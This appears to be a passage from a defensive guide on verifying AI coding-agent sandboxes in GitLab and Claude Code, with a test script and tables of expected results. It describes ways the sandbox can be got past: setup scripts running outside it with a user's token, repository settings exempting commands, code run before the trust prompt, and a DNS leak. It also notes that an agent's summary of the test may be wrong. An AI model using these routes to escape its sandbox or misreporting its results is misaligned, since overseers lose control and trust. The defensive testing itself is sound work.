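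GitLab runs the whole flow inside `srt`, but a project can define a `setup_script` that installs packages before the flow starts, and the runner executes that script outside the sandbox. The script can access all the flow's environment variables, including an access token belonging to the user who started the flow. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore influence what runs with another person's token. GitLab's *security considerations* recommends blocking direct pushes to the default branch and requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to the file that contains the script.

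### Code that runs before the user trusts a folder

The three Claude Code flaws that let a project run code before the trust prompt had a similar cause. In the clearest case, the code was a hook, which the per-command sandbox would not have contained.

In all three reports, Anthropic found that Claude Code had processed input from a folder before the user had decided to trust it. The fix was to ask the user before processing the input. Anthropic advises developers of other agents to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections like requests from the internet, because each can bring in data from a stranger even though it happens on the user's own machine.

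Claude Code merges some sandbox lists from every level of settings, including the project's. One of them is `excludedCommands`, which lists commands that run outside the sandbox. A repository could therefore include its own list, which could take effect once the developer accepts the prompt to trust the folder. It is worth reading the project's `.claude` folder in an ordinary text viewer before accepting.

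### A test that prints its own evidence

A sandbox's settings show only what it should do, so checking that it works requires making the agent attempt a few harmless actions that the policy forbids. GitLab suggests a test flow that prints the result of each attempt in the job log. The open-source project claude-sandbox has a command for a similar purpose. According to the project's *Verify the sandbox*, the command checks the live process and prints a summary table.

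The following script applies the same idea to a Linux or macOS sandbox. It needs a dummy secret, a file called `~/.ssh/dummy-secret` containing made-up text.

```bash
#!/bin/bash
check() {
  if "${@:2}" >/dev/null 2>&1
  then echo "$1: not blocked"
  else echo "$1: blocked"
  fi
}
check "write in project"      touch ./sandbox-test
check "write outside project" touch "$HOME/sandbox-test"
check "read dummy secret"     cat "$HOME/.ssh/dummy-secret"
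check "unlisted domain"       curl --fail --max-time 10 https://example.com
```

1. **Run the script without the sandbox.** All four lines should end in "not blocked". If one doesn't, the test itself has a problem, such as a missing file or no internet connection, and a "blocked" result inside the sandbox would prove nothing. On GitLab, `setup_script` can create the dummy secret and do this first run, because it works outside the sandbox.
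2. **Delete the two test files and have the agent run the script.** The agent must run it as a shell command in a normal session. Read the command's own output instead of the agent's summary, which may be wrong.
3. **Refuse any request for more access.** Claude Code may ask to approve the new domain or to retry a blocked action outside the sandbox. Accepting either would change what the test measures.
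4. **Look for the files on the host.** `sandbox-test` should exist in the project and not in the home folder.
5. **Ask the agent to open the dummy secret with its built-in file tool.** This checks the permission rules, which the script doesn't test.
6. **Start the agent with a dependency missing.** A disposable virtual machine without bubblewrap works for Claude Code. For GitLab, use a test project whose image doesn't contain `srt`.

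The documentation gives these expected results:

| Check | Claude Code, sandbox on, other settings at default | Claude Code with the settings shown earlier | GitLab flow with default rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in the project | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Write outside the project | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read the dummy secret | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Contact an unlisted domain | Blocked if the user declines | Blocked if the user declines | Blocked |
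| Start with a dependency missing | Warning, then runs unprotected | Refuses to start | Warning, then runs unprotected, unless the group requires the sandbox |

If every line is "not blocked", the sandbox is probably not running. If only the dummy secret is readable, the sandbox is on but its read rules are too loose, as they are by default in Claude Code. A successful request to `example.com` suggests that someone has allowed the domain or that the network rules didn't load.

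The missing-dependency check should test each cause of failure separately. On GitLab, a job without `srt` and a job that lacks permission to create namespaces both lose the sandbox, but with different messages. A team that tests only for a missing `srt` won't find out whether its runners allow namespaces.

GitLab's network rules need extra care because the same project file can have different effects. An administrator chooses whether projects may extend the network rules:

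| Entry in the project's file | If projects may extend the rules | If they may not |
|---|---|---|
| An additional allowed domain | GitLab adds it to the administrator's list | GitLab ignores it |
| An additional blocked domain | GitLab adds it | GitLab adds it |
| Access to all Unix sockets | Overrides the administrator's choice | Can only turn access off |

A good test flow also tries one domain that appears only in the project's list. GitLab reads the file only from the default branch, so a developer who edits it on another branch and runs the test there tests the old rules.

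A dummy secret can also reveal leaks that the script doesn't look for. If its text is unique, a security team can search for it in proxy logs and captured traffic, which is how Cereblab recognised planted secrets in the Grok upload. This works only if the team can read the decrypted traffic. Anthropic used a related technique after its phishing exercise. Employees had posted the malicious prompt in an internal Slack discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread to detect any agent that picked up the text.

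These checks are good at finding a sandbox that is off or badly configured, but they try only one route to each target. The domain check would have missed the DNS flaw in Docker Sandboxes, because the proxy did refuse unlisted websites. Formal verification, such as Hazmat's TLA+ specification, checks the design rather than the installed program, so it can't replace these tests or be replaced by them.

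Running the script by hand on every computer is impractical for a large company. *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs* (Smith, 2026) reports that administrators can now centrally set file, network and other rules for GitHub's Copilot agent in JetBrains code editors, and verify that the editors enforce them. If a product lacks this feature, a team can run the script automatically whenever it changes the system image, the operating system, the harness or the policy, since any of these changes can turn off a working sandbox.
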